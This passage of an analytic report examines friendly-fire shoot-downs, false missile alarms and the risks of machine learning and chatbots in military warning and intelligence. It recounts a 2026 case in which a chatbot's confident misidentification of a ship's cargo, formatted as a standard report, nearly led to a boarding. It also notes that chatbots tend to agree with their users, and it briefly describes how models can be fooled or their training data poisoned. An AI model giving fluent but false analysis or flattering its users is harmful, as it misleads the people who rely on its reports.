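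Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported early leaks from the investigation that blamed people rather than the equipment. Crowe found in his review that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, but he also wanted its designers to make crucial information stand out and to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A 1992 thesis described in The Black Vault's *Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* moved the emphasis from stress to organisation and context.

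Fogarty's report contains evidence for that view. Rogers had rearranged his team so that his most trusted officer advised him directly, which left a less experienced officer coordinating air defence. According to Crist, this removed a second check on the reports. The coordinator also struggled to authorise the missiles. Another operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted the request.

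### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In March 2003, during the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the criteria for this category were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. A descending aircraft could meet these criteria.

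The crew believed the classification. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, as they would expect from a missile. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't answer either, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that later inquiries found the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it. The magazine adds that the crew apparently lacked enough training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. The board said the crew were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of friendly flights.

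The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shoot-downs, an American F-16 pilot had fired at a Patriot radar that he thought was targeting him.

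In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of information between units and an operating method that was too automatic. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so many that Patriot radars were likely to misclassify a friendly aircraft sometimes, even if such errors were very rare.

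In the same war, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so about 18% of the targets they fired on (two of 11) were friendly aircraft. The second rate is much higher because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, which is known as a low base rate.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shoot-downs, put more weight than the task force did on the crews' uncritical trust in the machine. He argued that they had learned to follow drills and not to question the computer's output. The two explanations are compatible, because even if designers reduce the number of wrong classifications, crews will look for the remaining ones only if they expect them.

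### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for American retaliation. A few hours later, a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. A short-range missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in 2021, the error began when the crew moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by about 105 degrees. The radar detected an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport, but the display showed it approaching the city from the southwest.

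The operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target. He tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. The unit's rules required him to get permission before firing, even if he lost the connection. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and again about 30 seconds later. The Revolutionary Guards' air force commander said soon afterwards that the operator had had ten seconds to decide and had thought the airliner was a cruise missile.

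According to this account, the operator broke a rule that would have prevented the error. In June 1980, by contrast, the American officers followed their standing instruction despite their doubts.

Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and much of the account rests on information that only its military had. Canada lost many citizens and residents on the flight. Its Transportation Safety Board considered Iran's explanation plausible but said the report gave too little evidence for it. A separate Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shoot-down, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners while their missile crews were on high alert. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected Flight 752 whether or not the launcher was misaligned.

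### The missile that Patriot missed

The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, killing 28 people and wounding 97. Ding traced the failure to a known software error.

The error came from how the computer measured time. It counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, so its calculated time fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second it counted.

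The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

That mattered because Patriot tracked a missile by predicting where it would appear next. After the radar detected an object, the computer made this prediction from the object's speed and the time, and the system then searched only a small area around that point. If an object appeared there, the system treated it as a target; otherwise, it treated the first detection as false. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992) put the shift in the search area after 100 hours at 687 metres, enough for the radar to look in the wrong place.

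A slow clock alone should not have caused this, because the prediction depends on the difference between two times, and if both are wrong by the same amount, the error cancels. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion in only some parts of the software. This partial correction made the problem worse, because the computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error in the result.

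The system never confirmed a target, so the crew had no misleading alarm to question. But someone who understood the clock could have prevented the failure by restarting the computer, which took a minute or two and reset the count. According to GAO, Israeli data had shown two weeks before the attack that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. The Army then warned users that very long running times could cause trouble, but didn't say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

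### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the American aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at the ships. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The two people in the jet saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them, ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at another Super Hornet and narrowly missed.

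The crew of USS Gettysburg was getting poor information from several parts of the system. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a data link that kept dropping out, trouble with a surveillance aircraft's radar and faults in the ship's own means of identifying aircraft. After hours of fighting, the crew had to tell possible missiles from friendly aircraft returning to the carrier.

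The mistake unfolded over five minutes, according to the title of Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders recognised the danger too late for the call to help. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information he had. Crowe reached close to the opposite verdict on the Vincennes, although both captains had fired on an aircraft that their crews had misidentified. One difference is that the Gettysburg's captain knew friendly jets were returning to the carrier, so a fast-approaching object had a good chance of being one of them.

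In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also criticised the limited joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. On the Vincennes, one officer had suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

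### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States has lost at least four fighter jets to friendly forces in the war with Iran that began in 2026. Much less is known about these cases, because no full investigation has been published.

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of 1–2 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The statement doesn't specify the weapon or explain the misidentification.

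The fourth loss, on 4 December, was an F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. No air defence crew on the ground or at sea was involved. The finding is preliminary, and Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the full investigation is still under way. The Pentagon has said it will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

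These losses show that crews still misidentify friendly aircraft. People outside the investigations don't know what the systems displayed or how long the crews had to decide, so they can't say which of the three failures caused the losses.

### Applying the three tests

The table applies the three tests to each case. It uses one extra minute instead of ten because an approaching aircraft would have passed overhead or attacked long before ten minutes were up.

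| Case | Correct output | Better-informed operator | One more minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Disputed: without the military code, the captain might still have fired on an unidentified aircraft | Probably: the true altitude was on the consoles | Possibly, if someone had checked the altitude |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Yes | Yes: restarting the computer would have reset the clock | No |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Possibly: knowing how broad the missile category was gave a reason for doubt | Probably: the flight path was changing |
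| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes, if Iran's account is right | Probably: an operator who suspected the alignment would have distrusted the direction | Unclear: the connection to the centre had failed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Probably | Probably: investigators faulted the decision even on the information available | Probably: word of friendly fire was already spreading |

The Vincennes is the hardest case to classify. If Crist was right, the main failure was misunderstanding, because the crew had accurate altitude data but misread or ignored it. If Crowe was right, Rogers would have fired regardless of the altitude or the military code, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and he had no time to find out more. The main failure would then be lack of time, together with an instruction to assume that aircraft from Iran were hostile.

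Crist's reading seems somewhat more likely. Rogers had already shown he would let an unidentified aircraft come closer than planned, and a report that it was climbing would have given him a reason to keep waiting. But nobody can test this, and Rogers himself didn't single out the altitude.

Flight 752 is hard to classify for a different reason, because the wrong output began with a human mistake. Under the tests it still counts as inaccurate output, since the display showed its user a false direction. An investigator assigning blame would classify the same mistake as human error. Similarly, Dhahran counts partly as misunderstanding, although the Army had never told the crew what they needed to know.

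### How similar is this to nuclear warning?

In most of these cases, the sensors had detected a real object and the crew misjudged what it was. These cases are more like the Norwegian rocket of 1995 than the false missiles of June 1980, so a second kind of sensor would have helped less. Radar and infrared would both have confirmed that something was flying towards the Vincennes, but Rogers could not have learned the pilot's intentions from either.

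The air defence crews also had better reason to expect an attack than the American warning crews of 1980, who were working in peacetime. The Vincennes was already in a battle, and the Houthis had been firing at the Gettysburg's group for hours. A nuclear crisis would put warning crews in a situation closer to that of the air defence crews.

The risks of waiting also differ. A ship's captain who waits for certainty may lose the ship within a minute, while a leader with missile submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate.

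Air defence also puts few people between identifying a target and firing on it. Rogers heard his crew's reports and turned the key himself, and the operator who misidentified Flight 752 launched the missiles. In the American nuclear system, the warning crew's judgement has to pass through a conference and the president before anyone can launch. These extra people could catch an error, but only if they have evidence of their own. For example, Rogers's adviser passed the petty officer's false altitude report on to him because he trusted the petty officer.

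These cases can't show how often crews make such errors, because investigators report on disasters but seldom on the times a crew held its fire. In the month before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, according to the Department of Defense. Two of those aircraft were airliners, and neither was shot down.

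## What does machine learning change?

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 classified it by criteria that people had written, so the board of inquiry could read them and see that they were too broad. Software made by machine learning has no such written criteria. Engineers collect examples with known answers, such as satellite readings labelled "missile", "fire" or "sunlight". The program assigns a label to each example, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the program, now called a model, can label new readings. It gives each label a score, which people tend to read as a probability.

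Chatbots come from the same method applied to text. A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of writing, and further training makes it answer questions.

### What is in use and what is only planned

Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect the command networks from hackers.

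The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, brings intelligence together and helps staff choose targets. American forces struck 1,000 targets with its help on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

In missile warning, the most advanced known project is Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Based Infrared System, the satellites that detect launches by their heat. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the company planned to install the software in the ground stations and start using it operationally in 2025. It's unclear whether that happened.

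The Defense Innovation Unit's plan to combine sensor data is at an earlier stage. Companies had until 24 September to offer software for it, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The unit complained that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together and to keep up with new threats.

| Stage in late 2026 | System | Purpose |
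|---|---|---|
| In use | Maven Smart System | Intelligence and targeting in conventional war |
| In use | Chatbots for military staff | Searching intelligence, drafting reports |
| Due in service in 2025, unconfirmed | Northrop Grumman's track software | Removing false tracks from satellite data |
| Call for proposals | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combining sensor data on missiles and space threats |
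| Demonstration due by 2028 | Space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield | Shooting down missiles, with AI linking sensors and weapons |

The two systems in use have nothing to do with detecting a nuclear attack. Much less is public about Russia and China.

### What could better software improve?

Space Systems Command, the Space Force's development branch, says its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. "False alarm" here means a false track, a reading that resembles a missile until a person or machine rules it out, and not a false report of an attack.

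At that ratio, crews and their software find about five real launches a month among more than 200 tracks a day. If Northrop Grumman's software removed 80% of the false tracks, about 43 a day would remain, and one track in 241 would be real instead of one in 1,201. This is a rough estimate, because the 80% applies to one group of satellites and the monthly total may include others.

The need for such filtering is growing. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Software that uses more information about each object can better tell real tracks from false ones, so it can remove the false ones without the missed launches that a higher alarm threshold would cause.

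Combining sensors can help in a similar way. Suppose a satellite detects a faint heat source and a radar a faint echo at the same place and time. Each reading is too weak to raise an alarm alone, so software that handled each sensor separately would discard both. But if each reading multiplies the odds of a missile by 30, and the two sensors err independently, together they multiply the odds by 900.

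Agahi adds that AI could identify a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings before anyone mistook its output for an attack. Software also processes the last track of a night shift the same way as the first, while crews become less attentive. The students in Skitka's study did somewhat better overall with an aid that was usually right.

These hopes date back to at least 2019, when Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time. They also warned of automation bias, and expected governments to accept riskier kinds of automation if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. The benefits were then mostly theoretical. The 80% figure now quantifies one of them, though it comes from the company selling the software.

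The figure also omits how many real launches the software discards, which a commander needs to know. An operator can catch a false track that reaches her screen, but she never sees a real launch that the software has removed.

Measuring that second rate takes many real launches. To be about 95% confident that software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, engineers would need to see it classify about 3,000 of them without a miss. At five or so a month, that takes 46 years. Recordings of past launches shorten the wait considerably, as do missiles fired in wars, although most missiles in recent wars have had a much shorter range than those a nuclear warning system is meant to detect.

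A large attack is easier to detect than a small one. If software missed one missile in 100, and each miss was independent of the others, the chance of its missing all 200 missiles in a salvo would be practically zero. It could still miss a very small attack, or a large one if a fault made it misjudge every missile of the type used.

### No real attack to learn from

Engineers can train software to recognize missiles using plenty of real examples from test flights, space launches and wars. Northrop Grumman trained its software on real data. But engineers have no real examples for training software to recognize a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

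Models have to be trained on simulated attacks instead of real ones, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. They decide how many missiles the enemy fires first, whether it jams the radars, and what else is going on in the world. Petrov's training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and a model trained on such scenarios would also give a small one a low score. That score would have been correct in September 1983, when the alarm was false, but it would be wrong if an enemy opened with a few missiles to blind the radars.

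A model trained on simulated attacks may also learn to recognise the simulator. If simulated missiles have slightly smoother tracks than real ones, the model may treat smoothness as a sign of attack, and testing it on more simulated data won't expose the mistake because that data has the same flaw. A realistic simulation creates a different problem. NORAD's simulation in November 1979 was realistic enough to fool the crew, so a model trained on it would presumably also have classed the test data as an attack.

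One way to avoid these problems is to use models only to identify objects and leave people to judge whether the objects amount to an attack. Agahi argues for this division because the second judgement depends on a political and military context that AI may lack. The projects to reduce false tracks keep to this division, but software that combines radar and satellite data with other intelligence comes closer to judging whether an attack is under way.

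### When conditions differ from the training data

A model's test results apply to conditions like those in its training data. Engineers call a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use a distribution shift. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Maven's algorithms in 2024 reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Newer models are probably much better, but the drop in accuracy matters more here than the exact figures. An average over both kinds of weather would have overstated the algorithms' accuracy in snow.

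In missile warning, a war would cause the largest shift. Suppose the software removes 80% of false tracks in peacetime, leaving the crews about 1,300 a month to sort. In a war, explosions, burning fuel depots and short-range rockets triple the number of false tracks, and the software removes only half of them because many are unlike its training examples. The crews then have almost 10,000 a month to sort, more than seven times as many as in peacetime, and less time to do it.

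The sensors that supply a model's data also change. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning system. A model trained on the old satellites' readings may do worse on a new satellite's, even when both observe the same rocket. Engineers can retrain the model, but they need time to collect examples from the new satellite.

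Older software also failed in cases its designers hadn't planned for. The designers of the Greenland radar hadn't accounted for the moon, and those of the Soviet satellites hadn't accounted for sunlight reflected from high clouds. Both groups could later identify the missing case and deal with it, which is harder with a trained model. Engineers can add pictures of the moon to its training data, but retraining may change its answers on other inputs, so they have to test everything again.

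Data can also be out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Keating writes that the likely reason was outdated data in the system, and that Maven's part in the strike is still in question. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped if its record of the building was years out of date.

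### Confident errors

If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the tracks to which it gives a 90% probability of being missiles are missiles. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated.

One cause is the proportion of attacks in the training data. Engineers often train a model on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary nights, because a model trained on one attack among a million ordinary nights can be almost perfectly accurate by never reporting an attack. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers gives a reading a score of 99%. That score is correct for the training data, and it means that the reading is 99 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary night.

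The same reading makes an attack about 9% likely in a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 1,000, but only about 0.01% likely on a quiet night, when the chance is one in a million. Engineers can correct the score with Bayes' rule, but they need the base rate, which nobody knows. An operator who sees "99%" on the screen needs to know whether the engineers tried to correct it.

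Unfamiliar objects cause a second problem. A model with only the labels "missile", "fire" and "sunlight" has to divide its score among those three, whatever the sensor detects. A falling satellite might get 95% for "missile" because it resembles fires and sunlight even less. Adding a fourth label for unknown objects helps somewhat, but engineers can only supply examples of things they have thought of.

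Chatbots have a version of this too, and it depends heavily on training. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions designed to be hard.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model answered slightly more questions correctly, but the newer one gave a third as many wrong answers because it more often declined to answer. OpenAI argues that tests scored on accuracy alone reward guessing. Both models are now well behind the best, so their error rates don't describe today's chatbots, but the comparison still shows why a buyer should ask for the share of wrong answers as well as right ones.

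High scores on general questions also don't show how well a chatbot will interpret a fragment of intercepted conversation and an incomplete cargo list. The right answer in such cases is often that the evidence is insufficient, and few public tests resemble this task.

### Deceiving the sensors

Unlike weather, an enemy may try to fool a warning system. A trained model learns the boundary between missiles and other objects from examples, and that boundary can fall in places people wouldn't expect. Someone who can experiment with a copy of the model can search for a small change to an object that makes the model classify it differently. Keeping the software secret gives some protection, as long as nobody steals it.

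A nuclear power has more reason to hide an attack than to fake one, because a convincing fake would invite retaliation. But hiding an attack is difficult, since a large rocket burns for several minutes and a thousand of them can't be made to look like forest fires. A less noticeable method is to corrupt the data the model learns from, as in the Naval Postgraduate School's scenario of harmless drone swarms that teach a ship's AI to ignore an armed one. A third country or a terrorist group might have reason to fake an attack, but would have to deceive satellites and radars at the same time.

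Chatbots are easier to deceive because part of what they read is public, and anyone can publish a false shipping document. An analyst who asks a chatbot to combine open and secret sources may get a summary that gives the false document as much weight as an intercepted message.

### Outputs without visible reasons

In June 1980, engineers could explain the suspected fault in one sentence: a chip was putting twos where zeros belonged. A trained model's answer comes from a very large number of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason a person could check. Researchers can estimate which parts of an input mattered most, but these estimates take time to interpret and can mislead.

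GZERO Media (2026) recounts the journalist Katrina Manson's example of an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the AI at first, then came to trust it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the AI had picked them. He may have been right to accept them, but he had no way to tell which ones to refuse.

A model's opacity matters less where the operator can look at the evidence directly. Even if a satellite model is completely opaque, the crew can still ask whether the radar has a track. Opacity matters more when software combines all the evidence into one verdict, because the operator would have used that same evidence to check it.

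### A garbled number and a fluent sentence

The false missile counts of June 1980 were often absurd, and one exceeded the number of Soviet launchers. A faulty chip changed digits at random, which rarely produces a believable count.

A language model learns to produce text that resembles what people write, so when it gets a fact wrong, the wrong fact usually fits the sentence around it. When summarising a warning, it might report twelve missiles when there were none, but it would be unlikely to report more missiles than the enemy owns.

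| How the officers of 1980 recognised the error | Would it work on a false AI summary? |
|---|---|
| The numbers were impossible or didn't change as in an attack | Seldom, because the summary would probably be plausible |
| The command posts' displays disagreed | No, if every post received the same summary |
| The sensors had detected nothing | Yes, if the reader could still see the sensor readings |

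Readers don't make up for this by being more careful. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It also cites a Princeton paper in which chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gave people false confidence. A chatbot may therefore repeat an analyst's existing suspicion in well-written form.

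### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, told the story for CNN that September, citing four people familiar with it. The full article, which the website nuclear-news (2026) reprinted, describes these steps:

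1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
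5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's error and called the boarding off.

CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so government and commercial chatbots may not differ much.

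The third step probably did the most damage. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Officials who trusted such reports had learned to do so when an analyst had to work through the evidence to write one. NORAD's line tests had a similar flaw in 1980. They used the same format as real attack warnings, so in both cases the format implied work that nobody had done.

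Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the incident "a textbook example" of automation bias. He may be right, but he also acknowledges that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot, and CNN's account doesn't establish whether the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer.

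A correct identification of the cargo would have prevented the error. An analyst who knew how readily a chatbot can fill a gap with a guess would probably have prevented it too. Lack of time wasn't decisive, because officials found the mistake before anyone boarded. But some of CNN's sources said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts in particular trusted it uncritically. One said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

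The evidence is thinner than for the Cold War alarms, because it comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources and neither government seems to have given a public account. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon didn't answer CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, didn't immediately answer AFP's questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, collects Chinese analysts' reactions. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, blamed putting speed before verification.

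A source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which seems too strong. A wrongful boarding would have caused a serious dispute, and shots might have been fired, but a war would have required several further decisions.

The incident also involved intelligence analysis, not missile warning. No sensor raised an alarm, and no missile was expected to land within half an hour. Unlike a warning crew, which can't postpone an attack, the officials could postpone the boarding while they checked.

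However, Blair found that NORAD also considered strategic intelligence when it assessed a possible attack. A false report about the enemy's intentions could therefore make a later false alarm more convincing. If a chatbot's mistake had led a crew to think an attack was more likely, they would find that alarm harder to dismiss, even though the sensors used no AI.

### Would it have prevented the Cold War alarms?

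People who disagree about AI's effect on accuracy are partly disagreeing about which errors matter. We can use the known false alarms to check roughly what a good object-identification model would have changed.

| False alarm | Would such a model have helped? |
|---|---|
| Moon over Greenland, 1960 | Only if its examples had included a moonrise, and the radar had been in service for four days |
| Radar report off Oregon, October 1979 | Probably, if the object was a falling rocket part, since speed and altitude would help to identify it |
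| Test data at NORAD, November 1979 | No, because the data were designed to look like an attack |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | No, because the error arose after the analysis |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Probably, once the satellites had collected examples from the right season |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Not much, because it was a real rocket that resembled a military one |

A machine learning model helps most where a sensor mistakes one thing for another and engineers have had time to gather examples. This is useful because crews spend most of their working day on such readings. But test data and a broken chip caused two of the most serious American false alarms, and better identification of objects would not have prevented either.

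Agahi's other proposal, software that looks for faults, does apply to those two. In June 1980 the outgoing messages showed missiles that no sensor had detected. A few lines of ordinary code comparing the messages with the sensor data could have caught this without machine learning. A trained model might be useful for finding subtler faults that nobody had thought to write a check for, though it would also raise its own false alarms about the equipment.

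Supporters and critics of AI in warning can agree on nearly all of this, but they differ over whether good results on thousands of everyday tracks predict good results in a crisis. American satellites must have had far more launches to classify during the war with Iran than in an ordinary year, under conditions closer to a crisis than any test. The Space Force could use data it already has to compare the software's misses and false tracks before and during the war, which would be the best available evidence on distribution shift.

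## Which safeguards work against which failure?

After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD added a check that would have caught the faulty chip's errors. GAO describes programs that traced each warning message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. The same check would not have caught the test data of November 1979, which was already false when it reached the part of the system that wrote the messages. Most safeguards likewise help against one specific failure, and some make another worse, usually by taking up time.

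### Against inaccurate output

NORAD's new test centre was a working copy of the system in Cheyenne Mountain, so programmers no longer had to run simulated attacks on the live computers. But it couldn't keep out test data from other sites, such as a West Coast radar and an Australian ground station in March 1980.

NORAD's crew also got a display of the messages going out to the other command posts, and its commander in chief now had to release each warning. He could stop a false warning from a broken computer before it reached the bomber crews, but a real warning had to wait for him too. This delay was less serious because the satellites and some of the radars reported directly to the other posts.

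GAO expected these changes and a new format for line tests to prevent a repeat of the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. It didn't expect sensors to stop mistaking harmless objects for missiles, because nobody can build a system that allows for every exception. Four years later, Bowsher reported that NORAD had dealt with the known causes but that false events continued.

The number of serious alarms suggests that the repairs helped. Officers held six Threat Assessment Conferences between 1977 and 1983. One was in June 1978 and four (five by GAO's count) were between January 1979 and June 1980, which leaves at most one for the next three and a half years. The lowest-level calls about possible threats rose from 149 in 1980 to 255 in 1983, so crews were seeing more ambiguous data but escalating less of it. More careful officers could explain this as well as better computers could. NORAD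 also made the repairs after an unusually bad eighteen months, so some improvement was likely even without them.

Bowsher also described backup equipment that could bypass the main computers if some of them failed. It could do less than the main system, but it kept a single breakdown from stopping all warnings. This helps prevent a missed attack but does not prevent false alarms.

Independent sensors protect against false alarms from any single source, but crews have to wait for their readings. In Blair's schedule, strictly requiring both kinds of sensor to agree could leave the president two minutes to decide.

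### Reviews that look for the next fault

NORAD made its repairs after something had gone wrong. A fail-safe review is meant to find weaknesses earlier, by having independent experts with access to secret information search a country's nuclear systems for anything that could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews, one in 1990–92 and another under President Biden.

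The first review led to at least one known change. In the late 1990s the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles. The devices stop a crew from launching without authority, but they wouldn't stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false alarm.

The second review covered warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* quotes the Pentagon's plan to include "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems". The organisation's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress hadn't yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative is more likely to know because it worked with Congress to set up the review. The findings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made false alarms less likely.

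Reviewers may now need different methods. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. AI may undermine both assumptions. It can also affect a nuclear decision from outside the command system, for example through intelligence analysis. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship nearly affected a conventional operation in this way. A review limited to warning computers would miss such effects.

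A review is one of the easier safeguards to adopt because a government can order one without negotiating with anyone. The main danger is that officials may treat a finished review as proof of safety.

### Against misunderstanding

Operators could judge output better if the display showed which sensor each number came from and when the sensor took the reading. In June 1980, several telephone calls would have been unnecessary if the display had shown that no sensor had reported the 2,020 missiles. The age of the data matters too, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. But extra information takes time to read, and operators may ignore it, as the nurses in the Ohio State experiment apparently did. A display that showed a missile count only when it had a matching sensor reading would depend less on the operator's attention, although it could hide a real attack if the link to the sensors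 failed.

Amoroso and colleagues want designers to go further by flagging situations where operators are likely to rely too much on the machine, and by slowing down the most important decisions. They base these proposals on psychology and didn't test them. Other researchers have tested similar ideas, though not on warning crews.

| Design | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on how people come to over-rely on machines | Students in Skitka's flight simulator | They followed 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training |
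| The word "Verify" next to each instruction | Students in Skitka's flight simulator | No effect |
| A second person at the same screen | 48 pairs and 48 single students | No effect |
| Advice that arrives about a second later | 17 people in Baker's virtual-reality task | When the AI was wrong, 61% of answers were correct, compared with 50% |
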